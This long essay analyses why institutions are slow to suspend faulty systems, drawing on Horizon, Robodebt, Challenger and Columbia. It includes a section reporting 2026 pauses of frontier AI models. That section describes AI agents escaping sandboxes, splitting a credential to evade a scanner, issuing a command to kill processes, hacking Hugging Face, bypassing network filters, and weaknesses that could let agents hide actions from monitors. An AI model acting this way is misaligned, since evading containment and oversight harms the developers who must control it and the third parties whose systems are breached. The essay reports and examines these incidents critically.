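Nobody had the job of withdrawing COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in several American states have used its scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white ones, though the company that made it disputed the analysis. That year the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the scores at sentencing, subject to some warnings. The court was deciding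 an appeal about one man's sentence, not whether the state should keep the program. Any judge could have ignored a score, but Perez argues that COMPAS had become part of the courts' work without anyone creating a process to review, suspend or withdraw it.

Even when a system has an owner, that person may profit from it and so, as Perez points out, may have no incentive to interrupt it. At the insurer, wrongful refusals save money. If the head of claims's bonus depends on the cost per claim, a fault that makes the agent refuse valid claims will make her performance look better. This is one argument for giving someone outside her team the authority to suspend the agent.

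### The Post Office and Horizon

Two government scandals are documented well enough to check these explanations against what people knew at the time. Britain's Horizon was accounting software and Australia's Robodebt automated a simple calculation, so neither was AI in the modern sense. But in both cases, an organisation trusted a computer over people who told it the computer was wrong.

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing the Horizon software in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls the software reported. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that used Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

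The sub-postmasters were the first to know that something was wrong, since they could see money disappearing from their accounts for no apparent reason. Many later remembered the helpline telling them that nobody else had this problem. Engineers at Fujitsu, which supplied the software, knew about particular bugs from the early years and dealt with them one by one. This looks much like what Vaughan described. Each bug had an explanation and a fix, so it didn't count as evidence against Horizon as a whole.

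In August 2010, Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, wrote an internal report defending the software. He considered whether to commission an independent review, but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court. He also warned that if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system, it would have to halt its prosecutions and might face questions about people it had already sent to prison. That autumn, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a bug that had affected dozens of branches. Their notes list the possible effect on current court cases as one of the problems if the bug became widely known.

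In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting software. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting people on the basis of Horizon data, but it didn't pass the advice on to those already convicted. It went on defending the software until December 2019, when a High Court judge found that bugs could cause, and had caused, shortfalls in branch accounts. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams concluded in 2025 that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors.

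Switching costs explain very little of why the Post Office kept relying on Horizon's figures. It needed software to run its branches, and it was still using a version of Horizon in 2025. But it could have narrowed the system's use by keeping the tills working and no longer treating the shortfalls they showed as proof of debt or theft. This became harder as convictions accumulated, because each one made the consequences of admitting that the evidence was unreliable more serious. Escalation of commitment fits this pattern well. Automation bias helps explain why investigators and courts believed the figures at first, but it can't explain why people who had read about the bugs kept defending the figures.

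### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much in welfare payments. A person's entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only her income for the whole year, so the scheme divided that income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between January and June, lost her job, and claimed benefits from July. She earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing afterwards. The scheme would assume she earned A$1,000 in all 26, so she would appear to have hidden wages while claiming benefits. If she couldn't prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, the government told her to pay the money back.

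*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) points out that this required recipients to prove their innocence, and that Michigan's MiDAS system did the same to people claiming unemployment benefits from 2013 to 2015. It also let the government treat silence as agreement. Many people who owed nothing paid anyway, and their payments made the scheme look successful.

Robodebt ran for nearly four years. In late 2014, before it began, government lawyers advised that using averaged income to establish debts did not fit the law. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that the proposal put before the cabinet left out this advice. The government was counting on more than A$1 billion in savings. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed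 nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no way to learn of the rulings. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, and the department that had asked for it left it as a draft.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. By then, its Solicitor-General had advised that the practice was unlawful, and a test case was before the Federal Court. The court set aside the debt in that case later that month. A federal judge subsequently found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

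Delay was easier because one department ran the scheme and another was in charge of the law behind it. Carney could cancel the debt in front of him but not the scheme that produced it, much as the Wisconsin court could rule only on one man's sentence. But ministers and senior officials clearly had the power to stop Robodebt, and lawyers had given them grounds to do so several times. Confusion about who was responsible can't explain why they didn't. The savings were already in the budget, and the people paying for the error were poor and dealt with the government one at a time.

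This kind of delay also occurred in a Dutch case, with a system closer to modern AI than old accounting software or simple sums. From 2013 to 2019, the country's tax authority used a self-learning algorithm that flagged childcare benefit applications as possible fraud and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Frimpong reports that a parliamentary committee found the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families.

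These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often people under the same pressures stop a system promptly. They do suggest that the gentler explanations for why a system keeps running, such as drifting standards and misplaced trust, apply mainly to its early years. By the end, people at the Post Office and in the Australian government had been told that something was seriously wrong, and better monitoring would have given them more of the kind of evidence they were already ignoring.

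### What finally ends a system's use

Redden and colleagues looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, and found 61. Eighteen of these cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, before any confirmed use. Another twelve systems ended during development or after a pilot. Of the 31 that had gone into use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge.

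The researchers also recorded what had contributed to each of the 61 decisions, often several factors. The most common, in 31 cases, was the agency's own concern about whether the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society groups contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24, and legal action to 19, though nine of those 19 were bans passed by city councils rather than lawsuits. The list leaves out systems that agencies dropped without telling anyone, and it has no comparison group of criticised systems that stayed in use. It therefore shows what tends to come before a cancellation, but not how likely a lawsuit or a news story is to cause one.

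*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) partly fills this gap by including algorithms that stayed in use. It studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, of which 24 had been abandoned somewhere. Owners chose to drop most of the abandoned ones, which agrees with Perez's finding that owners made the largest share of the stops. But owners may make that choice under pressure. Oregon's Department of Human Services had worked for four years on an algorithm to screen reports of child abuse. It decided to stop using the algorithm two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it, and during those weeks a US senator had contacted the department with questions.

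Publicity seems to have mattered a great deal. Owners were more likely to respond quickly when complaints spread widely online, and systems were less likely to change or disappear when owners settled complaints in private. Zoom, for example, ignored complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin until one went viral, and then invited its author to a call. He came away satisfied, but everyone else learned little about what the company had promised. An insurer that quietly pays each customer who complains about a refusal would treat those customers well, but it would also take out of the dispute the people most likely to discover that they were part of a pattern. The Post Office's helpline also kept people from discovering that they were part of a pattern, but it treated them more harshly.

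Some owners began by attacking their critics. When a user of a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States posted that it had given her harmful advice, a vice-president of the association publicly accused her of lying. The vice-president later withdrew the accusation, and the association abandoned the chatbot. It had recently dismissed the helpline staff whom the chatbot replaced.

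Courts can force an unwilling owner to stop, but they are slow. Johnson and colleagues found that every case that ended through a court or an enforcement agency took much longer than the others, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they reached a settlement. Ending a similar system in Arkansas took three years. Few of the people harmed by such systems can pay for such a case, which helps explain why an owner can often put off stopping.

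Stopping a system also tends to cause its owner less trouble than Ismay feared. He worried that doubting Horizon would reopen past convictions, and at the Post Office it eventually did. But Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm after using it never went back over its earlier decisions. They didn't screen rejected job applications again or reopen closed child welfare cases. Britain's exam boards were an exception in 2020, when they replaced grades assigned by an algorithm with teachers' assessments.

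## What happened when frontier AI models were suspended?

The Post Office defended Horizon for about twenty years, and Robodebt ran for nearly four. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or held back frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, several times in 2026, usually for days or weeks. Customers lost a product in only one of these cases, when the US government ordered the suspension.

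### The June directive

Anthropic received a US export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not tell which users were foreign nationals, it cut off everyone's access to the affected models that day. Its other models stayed available.

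The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic gathered that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which it thought was far too little to justify recalling a commercial product.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. By the end of August, some of Anthropic's partners also had access to Mythos 5. But on the day the suspension began, customers could not have known what would end it. Anthropic said it was working to restore access as soon as possible but named no test the models would have to pass. A company would struggle to show that it had fixed a problem without knowing exactly what the government was worried about.

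Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption but did not estimate their losses. It described the product as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but Asia Times notes that both models had come out only three days before the suspension. Hardly anyone could have reorganised their work around them, and most customers could go back to whichever model they had used the week before. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a government cut off a model that organisations had relied on for a year.

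The order may have a more lasting downside. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. These controls would be a burden, and many users would dislike them. They would also let a developer comply with a similar order next time by narrowing access instead of suspending it for everyone.

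### OpenAI's long-running model

Some time before July, OpenAI suspended a model that only its own staff could use. The company had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains what led to the suspension.

In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub. In another test, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them later. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. Earlier models had usually given up at such obstacles.

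OpenAI decided on its own to stop using the model internally. Customers were unaffected because they had never had access to it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also gave staff a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. If the monitor raises a false alarm, the user can tell the model to continue.

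OpenAI then replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, though OpenAI did not publish what share they caught. The company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This was a sensible restart test because it used the failures that had caused the suspension, but it provides much less evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

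OpenAI's judgement of severity is also open to question. In one case that it classed as minor, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command did no damage, but only because it timed out. A stricter reviewer might have treated the incident as a reason to wait.

OpenAI doesn't say how long the suspension lasted, only that access had returned several weeks before 20 July. It also doesn't estimate what the suspension cost. The main drawback it mentions is that the first version of the safeguards interrupted people's work more often than necessary.

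### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that fairly reassuring account on 20 July. The same day, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, along with four services that Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name.

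OpenAI already monitored its main training runs and the internal use of its frontier models. In August, it acknowledged that it had not extended this monitoring to every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

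OpenAI had another reason for the delay besides the attack. It had said on 7 August that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development, as its policy required, and voluntarily informed the White House. Astra had no part in the attack. OpenAI was therefore taking a precaution and responding to an incident at the same time, and it has not said how much of the delay each caused.

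Much of the company carried on. Fortune lists smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer-facing products among the things that continued.

OpenAI tied the restart to stronger isolation and wider monitoring. Under the new arrangements, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

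OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large training run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was released on 3 September, less than four weeks after its delay was announced. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed.

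OpenAI said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. It estimated that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The pause ended after two weeks, but the monitoring will need that extra computing power for as long as it runs.

The company had begun training the model behind the attack in May or June, and it conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

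### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new arrangements failed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that should have been offline got through a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it kept going, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the review began. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

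The agent did little damage. It tried to identify the author of a blog post and failed. OpenAI was alarmed because it had judged the training safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more security testing.

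In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont writes that the pause followed a different disclosure, that OpenAI's agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Both may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI cited the failure of 20 September in its explanation.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. Before restarting, the company set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The company also said it would never resume training the model that had reached the chatbot.

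OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when the company stopped the first run. It decided on the wider pause later, so most of the affected work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

People could read OpenAI's conditions for the restart in advance, which Anthropic's customers could not do in June, but OpenAI alone decided whether it had met them. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes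 that they had not verified the fixes. According to Exame, OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also said it would hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company needed to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls this a delay, whereas CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes it as a decision not to release the model. Outsiders can't tell which it is unless OpenAI publishes what a model has to do to meet the bar.

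### Anthropic's paused tests

Anthropic found a similar problem only after OpenAI disclosed its own. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing records of its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside partner's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August.

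Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it responded by pausing external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It also briefly paused its internal cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Customers kept their access to Fable 5 and Anthropic's other products, and lower-risk training continued.

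Anthropic restarted the internal tests after adding a classifier, an automated filter that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. For outside tests, it asked partners to commit to a list of precautions, such as checking before every test that the environment is closed. By 31 August most of the training had resumed. Some risky environments still needed human review, and others needed a better classifier. Anthropic could assess each environment separately, so the riskiest ones did not delay the rest.

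Suspending a safety test limits what a developer can learn about its model's capabilities. While the outside cyber evaluations were suspended, Anthropic was getting less independent information about the dangers of its next models. It did not quantify this loss.

Anthropic did say more about what it gave up for precautions it took in the spring, months before it discovered the incidents. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use too long.

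Anthropic had been less open earlier. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause in training, which had probably been under way when Axios published its report.

### A delay with no incident behind it

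On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he did not attribute the decision to any specific incident.

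Amodei also disclosed a pause on the general release of new frontier models, but it is unclear whether it is still in force. Scripps News writes that Anthropic "has paused" such releases, while Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, writes that the pause lasted until the company had improved its classifiers for detecting misuse, so it may already be over. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

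All the models customers were using stayed available. Anthropic restricted its own use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. Its smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected this to make up for some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it.

Pretraining will start in January if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Otherwise the company will extend the delay. It also plans to wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model to help develop the next one.

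Amodei wrote of "costly delays" but did not quantify them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial time because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

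Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. But a single day's price is weak evidence that markets reward caution. The shares had been trading for only eleven days and had already swung widely, with the company's value falling from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. Nolan also mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and these may have led some people to buy shares.

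The rise shows that a developer can announce a delay without its share price collapsing, but no customer was paying for the postponed model yet. Investors might react very differently if Anthropic suspended Fable for six weeks and lost the revenue from it.

### The cases compared

The government forced the suspension in June. In every other case, the company that had built the model made the decision itself.

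| Case | Evidence | What stopped | What stayed on | How long | What allowed restart | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Reported jailbreak | All access | Anthropic's other models | 19 days for Fable 5 | No condition announced at the start | Disruption to customers |
| OpenAI's long-running model, before July | Misconduct in internal use | Staff access | OpenAI's products | Not disclosed | New safeguards, tested on past failures | Interruptions to staff work |
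| OpenAI's training, July and August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's cyber capability | Some training and tool use | Products and smaller-scale training | Two weeks for some training; largest run held until 28 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Research delays; about 20% extra computing for monitored work |
| OpenAI's training, September | Agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of the top models | Products | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Gap closed and defences tested | No figure |
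| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | Release | The earlier Astra model | No end date given | Meeting OpenAI's "bar" | No figure |
| Anthropic's tests and training, summer | Unauthorised access during tests | Cyber tests and riskier training | Products and lower-risk training | Several weeks for training | New classifier and rules for partners | Lost testing time |
| Anthropic's next model, November | No specific incident | Pretraining; general release of new frontier models | Products and smaller-scale research | At least six weeks for pretraining | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | More than 100 staff moved |

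Only the first two rows involve a model that people had been using for ordinary work, and in the second those people were OpenAI's own employees. The other decisions mostly affected models in training, in testing or awaiting release. Suspending a model in use interrupts everything that depends on it, often on the same day. If a model's release is delayed, the developer may lose ground to its rivals, but its customers can carry on as before because nobody has built on the model yet.

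Suppose the insurer's claims agent had run on a frontier model throughout 2026. None of the pauses in training would have required the head of claims to reassign any claims. But if the agent had run on Fable 5, she would have lost it on the evening of 12 June, with no notice and no return date, and the success of the training pauses would not have helped her.

It also matters whether a suspension responds to an incident or tries to prevent one. After an incident, the company has a specific failure to fix and can test the fix before it restarts the model. OpenAI, for example, could replay the sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved and check whether the network gap was closed. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a model is safe, but failing one would show that the problem hasn't been fixed.

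The November delay has no such test. Anthropic will begin pretraining when it is satisfied, and people outside the company have little to check that judgement against. A precaution can be more specific. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, it had a written definition of the "Critical" level and a policy requiring stronger safeguards before release, though it still decided for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. By Anthropic's account, the June order was also a precaution, because nobody had shown the company a jailbreak that led to harm. That order was the least specific of all about what would count as a fix.

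### What the companies left running

No developer in these cases chose to take an existing product away from its customers, as one would expect from institutional inertia. Withdrawing a product loses revenue and draws complaints from users, while pausing a training run mainly inconveniences the company's own researchers. Axios reported in August that both companies were slowing or pausing some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

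A more favourable explanation is that most of the incidents happened in training or in tests, where developers often run models without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later tested its production safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, suspending its products would have seriously disrupted customers while removing very little risk.

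But the argument depends heavily on those safeguards. OpenAI built a test based on the attack and ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released. Without the production safeguards, Sol tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of the tests, whereas Astra never did. So OpenAI was relying on other controls to contain a model it knew tended to misbehave in this way. METR and Redwood's review suggests that some of OpenAI's safeguards had weaknesses. The decision to keep the products running may have been sound, but nobody outside the company had enough information to confirm it.

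Inertia is easier to see before the companies decided to act. OpenAI missed early signals of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic didn't notice its own first incident for about three months. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings. In September, OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop a single training run despite having an alert. Once senior people decided on a suspension, they could carry it out quickly. For example, Anthropic cut off two models on the day it received the order.

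This differs from the later years of Horizon and Robodebt, when people in charge knew about the fault and kept going. But the comparison may make the AI companies look better than they should, because we mostly know about these suspensions from the companies themselves. The companies often disclosed a suspension after the work had restarted, as OpenAI did with its long-running model and Anthropic did with most of its training. If either company considered a suspension and decided against it, there may be no public record of it.

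In September OpenAI used its strongest models to do the extra security testing it had promised before a restart, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models found flaws that people had missed, but the pause could not be complete while they were running. Anthropic would face the same difficulty if it suspended Claude.

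## Should suspension require proof of catastrophic failure?

Anthropic's main complaint about the order of June 2026 was that the government had shown it too little evidence. Some people would go further and require proof that a useful AI system will fail catastrophically before anyone suspends it. This demand combines three questions that need separate answers: how severe the feared harm must be, how probable it must be, and whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to stop the system or those who want to keep it running.

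The insurer could answer each question strictly or leniently.

| | Stopping is hard | Stopping is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The agent could bankrupt the insurer | The agent could refuse a group of valid claims |
| Probability | An investigation has confirmed the fault | Several handlers have separately reported it |
| Burden of proof | The head of claims must show that the agent is faulty | The team that runs the agent must show that it works |

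A company doesn't have to require equally strong evidence for every fault. It might sensibly ignore weak evidence of small errors but act on weak evidence of a fault that could bankrupt it.

The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose claims handlers recheck 50 claims that an AI agent refused and find three mistakes, which could mean a fault or just bad luck. On this evidence, the agent keeps running if the head of claims has to prove that it is faulty, but stops if the agent's team has to prove that it works.

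### Challenger

The engineers who tried to delay the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 found that the burden of proof had moved to them. The seals that Vaughan wrote about were rubber rings in the joints of the booster rockets. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the launch temperature would be about 26°F. The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and gas had leaked badly past them. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to close a gap, so the engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

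The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains the engineers' testimony about that evening's conference call. NASA managers asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, which suggested that cold was not the cause. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the parts himself and that the colder flight had leaked much more. One NASA manager said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

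Thiokol's managers then left the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague objected to launching, but the managers decided that the temperature data was "inconclusive", in the words of one witness to the Rogers Commission, and returned to recommend a launch. One of the joints failed the next morning, and Challenger was lost.

Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, so inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait, but that evening it became a reason to launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, testified: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Nobody could have proved it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held in spite of the cold.

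NASA had called off the previous day's launch because of crosswinds. It had a limit for wind, so nobody had to prove that the shuttle would crash.

The launch decision suffered from poor communication as well as a flawed standard of proof. A NASA manager who knew about the dispute decided not to tell the senior officials responsible for the launch. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

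### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA engineers faced a similar demand when they only wanted to find out whether anything was wrong. About 82 seconds after Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Cameras recorded the strike but not clearly enough to show the damage, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA (2013) notes that procedures for such requests had long existed but people had rarely used them.

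In their account, published by Spaceflight Now, the investigators counted three separate requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers wanted the engineers to show a definite need for the images, but the engineers could hardly do that without seeing the wing. NASA never obtained the images. The foam had made a hole in the wing's heat protection, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

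Past experience had made foam seem harmless. In October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on another flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers classified this incident as less serious than any earlier loss of foam from that spot, and set a deadline for action that fell after the next launch. They were also under pressure to deliver a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent staff a screensaver that counted down to that date.

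Photographs might not have saved the crew, since any rescue would have been difficult and risky. The board also concluded, according to findings published by Spaceflight Now, that people had enough information during the flight to work out what the foam had done. But taking a photograph would have been a very small burden compared with losing a shuttle and its crew. Investigating a system should require much less evidence than stopping it. The head of claims shouldn't have to prove that the agent is faulty before handlers may recheck 200 of its refusals.

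A high standard of proof can also keep evidence from emerging, because people tend to keep quiet about doubts they can't prove. The board thought that managers might have changed their view of the risk before both accidents if they had had more information. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's examples of missing information, including images nobody obtained and concerns nobody voiced.

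### Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether to shut down Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio that was running and earning money. In late 2000 and early 2001, operators of other plants had found cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, pressure could force the nozzle out, and the reactor would lose cooling water. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

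The NRC's staff had plenty of evidence that Davis-Besse's nozzles were cracked, but they had not seen a crack. All six other plants of the same make had inspected their nozzles and found cracking. FirstEnergy itself estimated that Davis-Besse had between one and nine leaking nozzles, although the plant's licence allowed none. The staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but never issued it. The NRC instead accepted FirstEnergy's offer to shut down on 16 February and take some precautions until then, such as running the reactor slightly cooler.

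The NRC's inspector general investigated this decision and published a critical report in December 2002, which Arora (2013) reproduces. Under the rules, the NRC could act whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant was safe. But many staff told investigators they were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation, and the inspector general called this burden unreasonably high. One senior official said the agency was reluctant to act in "gray" cases because it wanted to be sure of winning in court.

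Two details in the report show how the burden of proof can shift without anyone deciding to shift it. Advisers to the commissioners asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but unsafe a few days later. The staff had no good answer because they had chosen the date for convenience, but the same objection would defeat any deadline. The staff also voted twice on FirstEnergy's offer. In the first vote, three wanted to go ahead with the shutdown order. A manager then asked a narrower question, whether they expected a serious accident before 16 February, and everyone agreed that one was unlikely.

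When the plant stopped in February, inspectors found cracks in five of its 69 nozzles, no worse than the staff had predicted. Workers repairing the nozzles then found a cavity nobody had been looking for. Corrosion had eaten about six inches into the steel lid, leaving only an inner lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the coolant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, called this the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

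Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected most of the inspector general's criticism on behalf of the whole commission. He denied that the staff had required absolute proof and pointed out that their predictions about the cracks had been correct. He also thought it unfair to judge them by corrosion they hadn't known about.

He was right that the cavity doesn't show that the staff misjudged the cracks, and the lining did hold for the extra weeks. But the staff had asked only whether one known fault would cause an accident before a certain date. A doubtful system may have other faults, which people often find only after it has stopped.

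### When the metrics look good

In April 2025, OpenAI faced a lower-stakes choice between good results and vague unease. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company came to release an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured.

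OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Within three days of the release, it had changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem and begun a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The favourable results were not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which can reward a model for agreeing with people, and then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. The testers had not identified the fault, but they were the only people in the process whose judgement didn't depend on users' approval.

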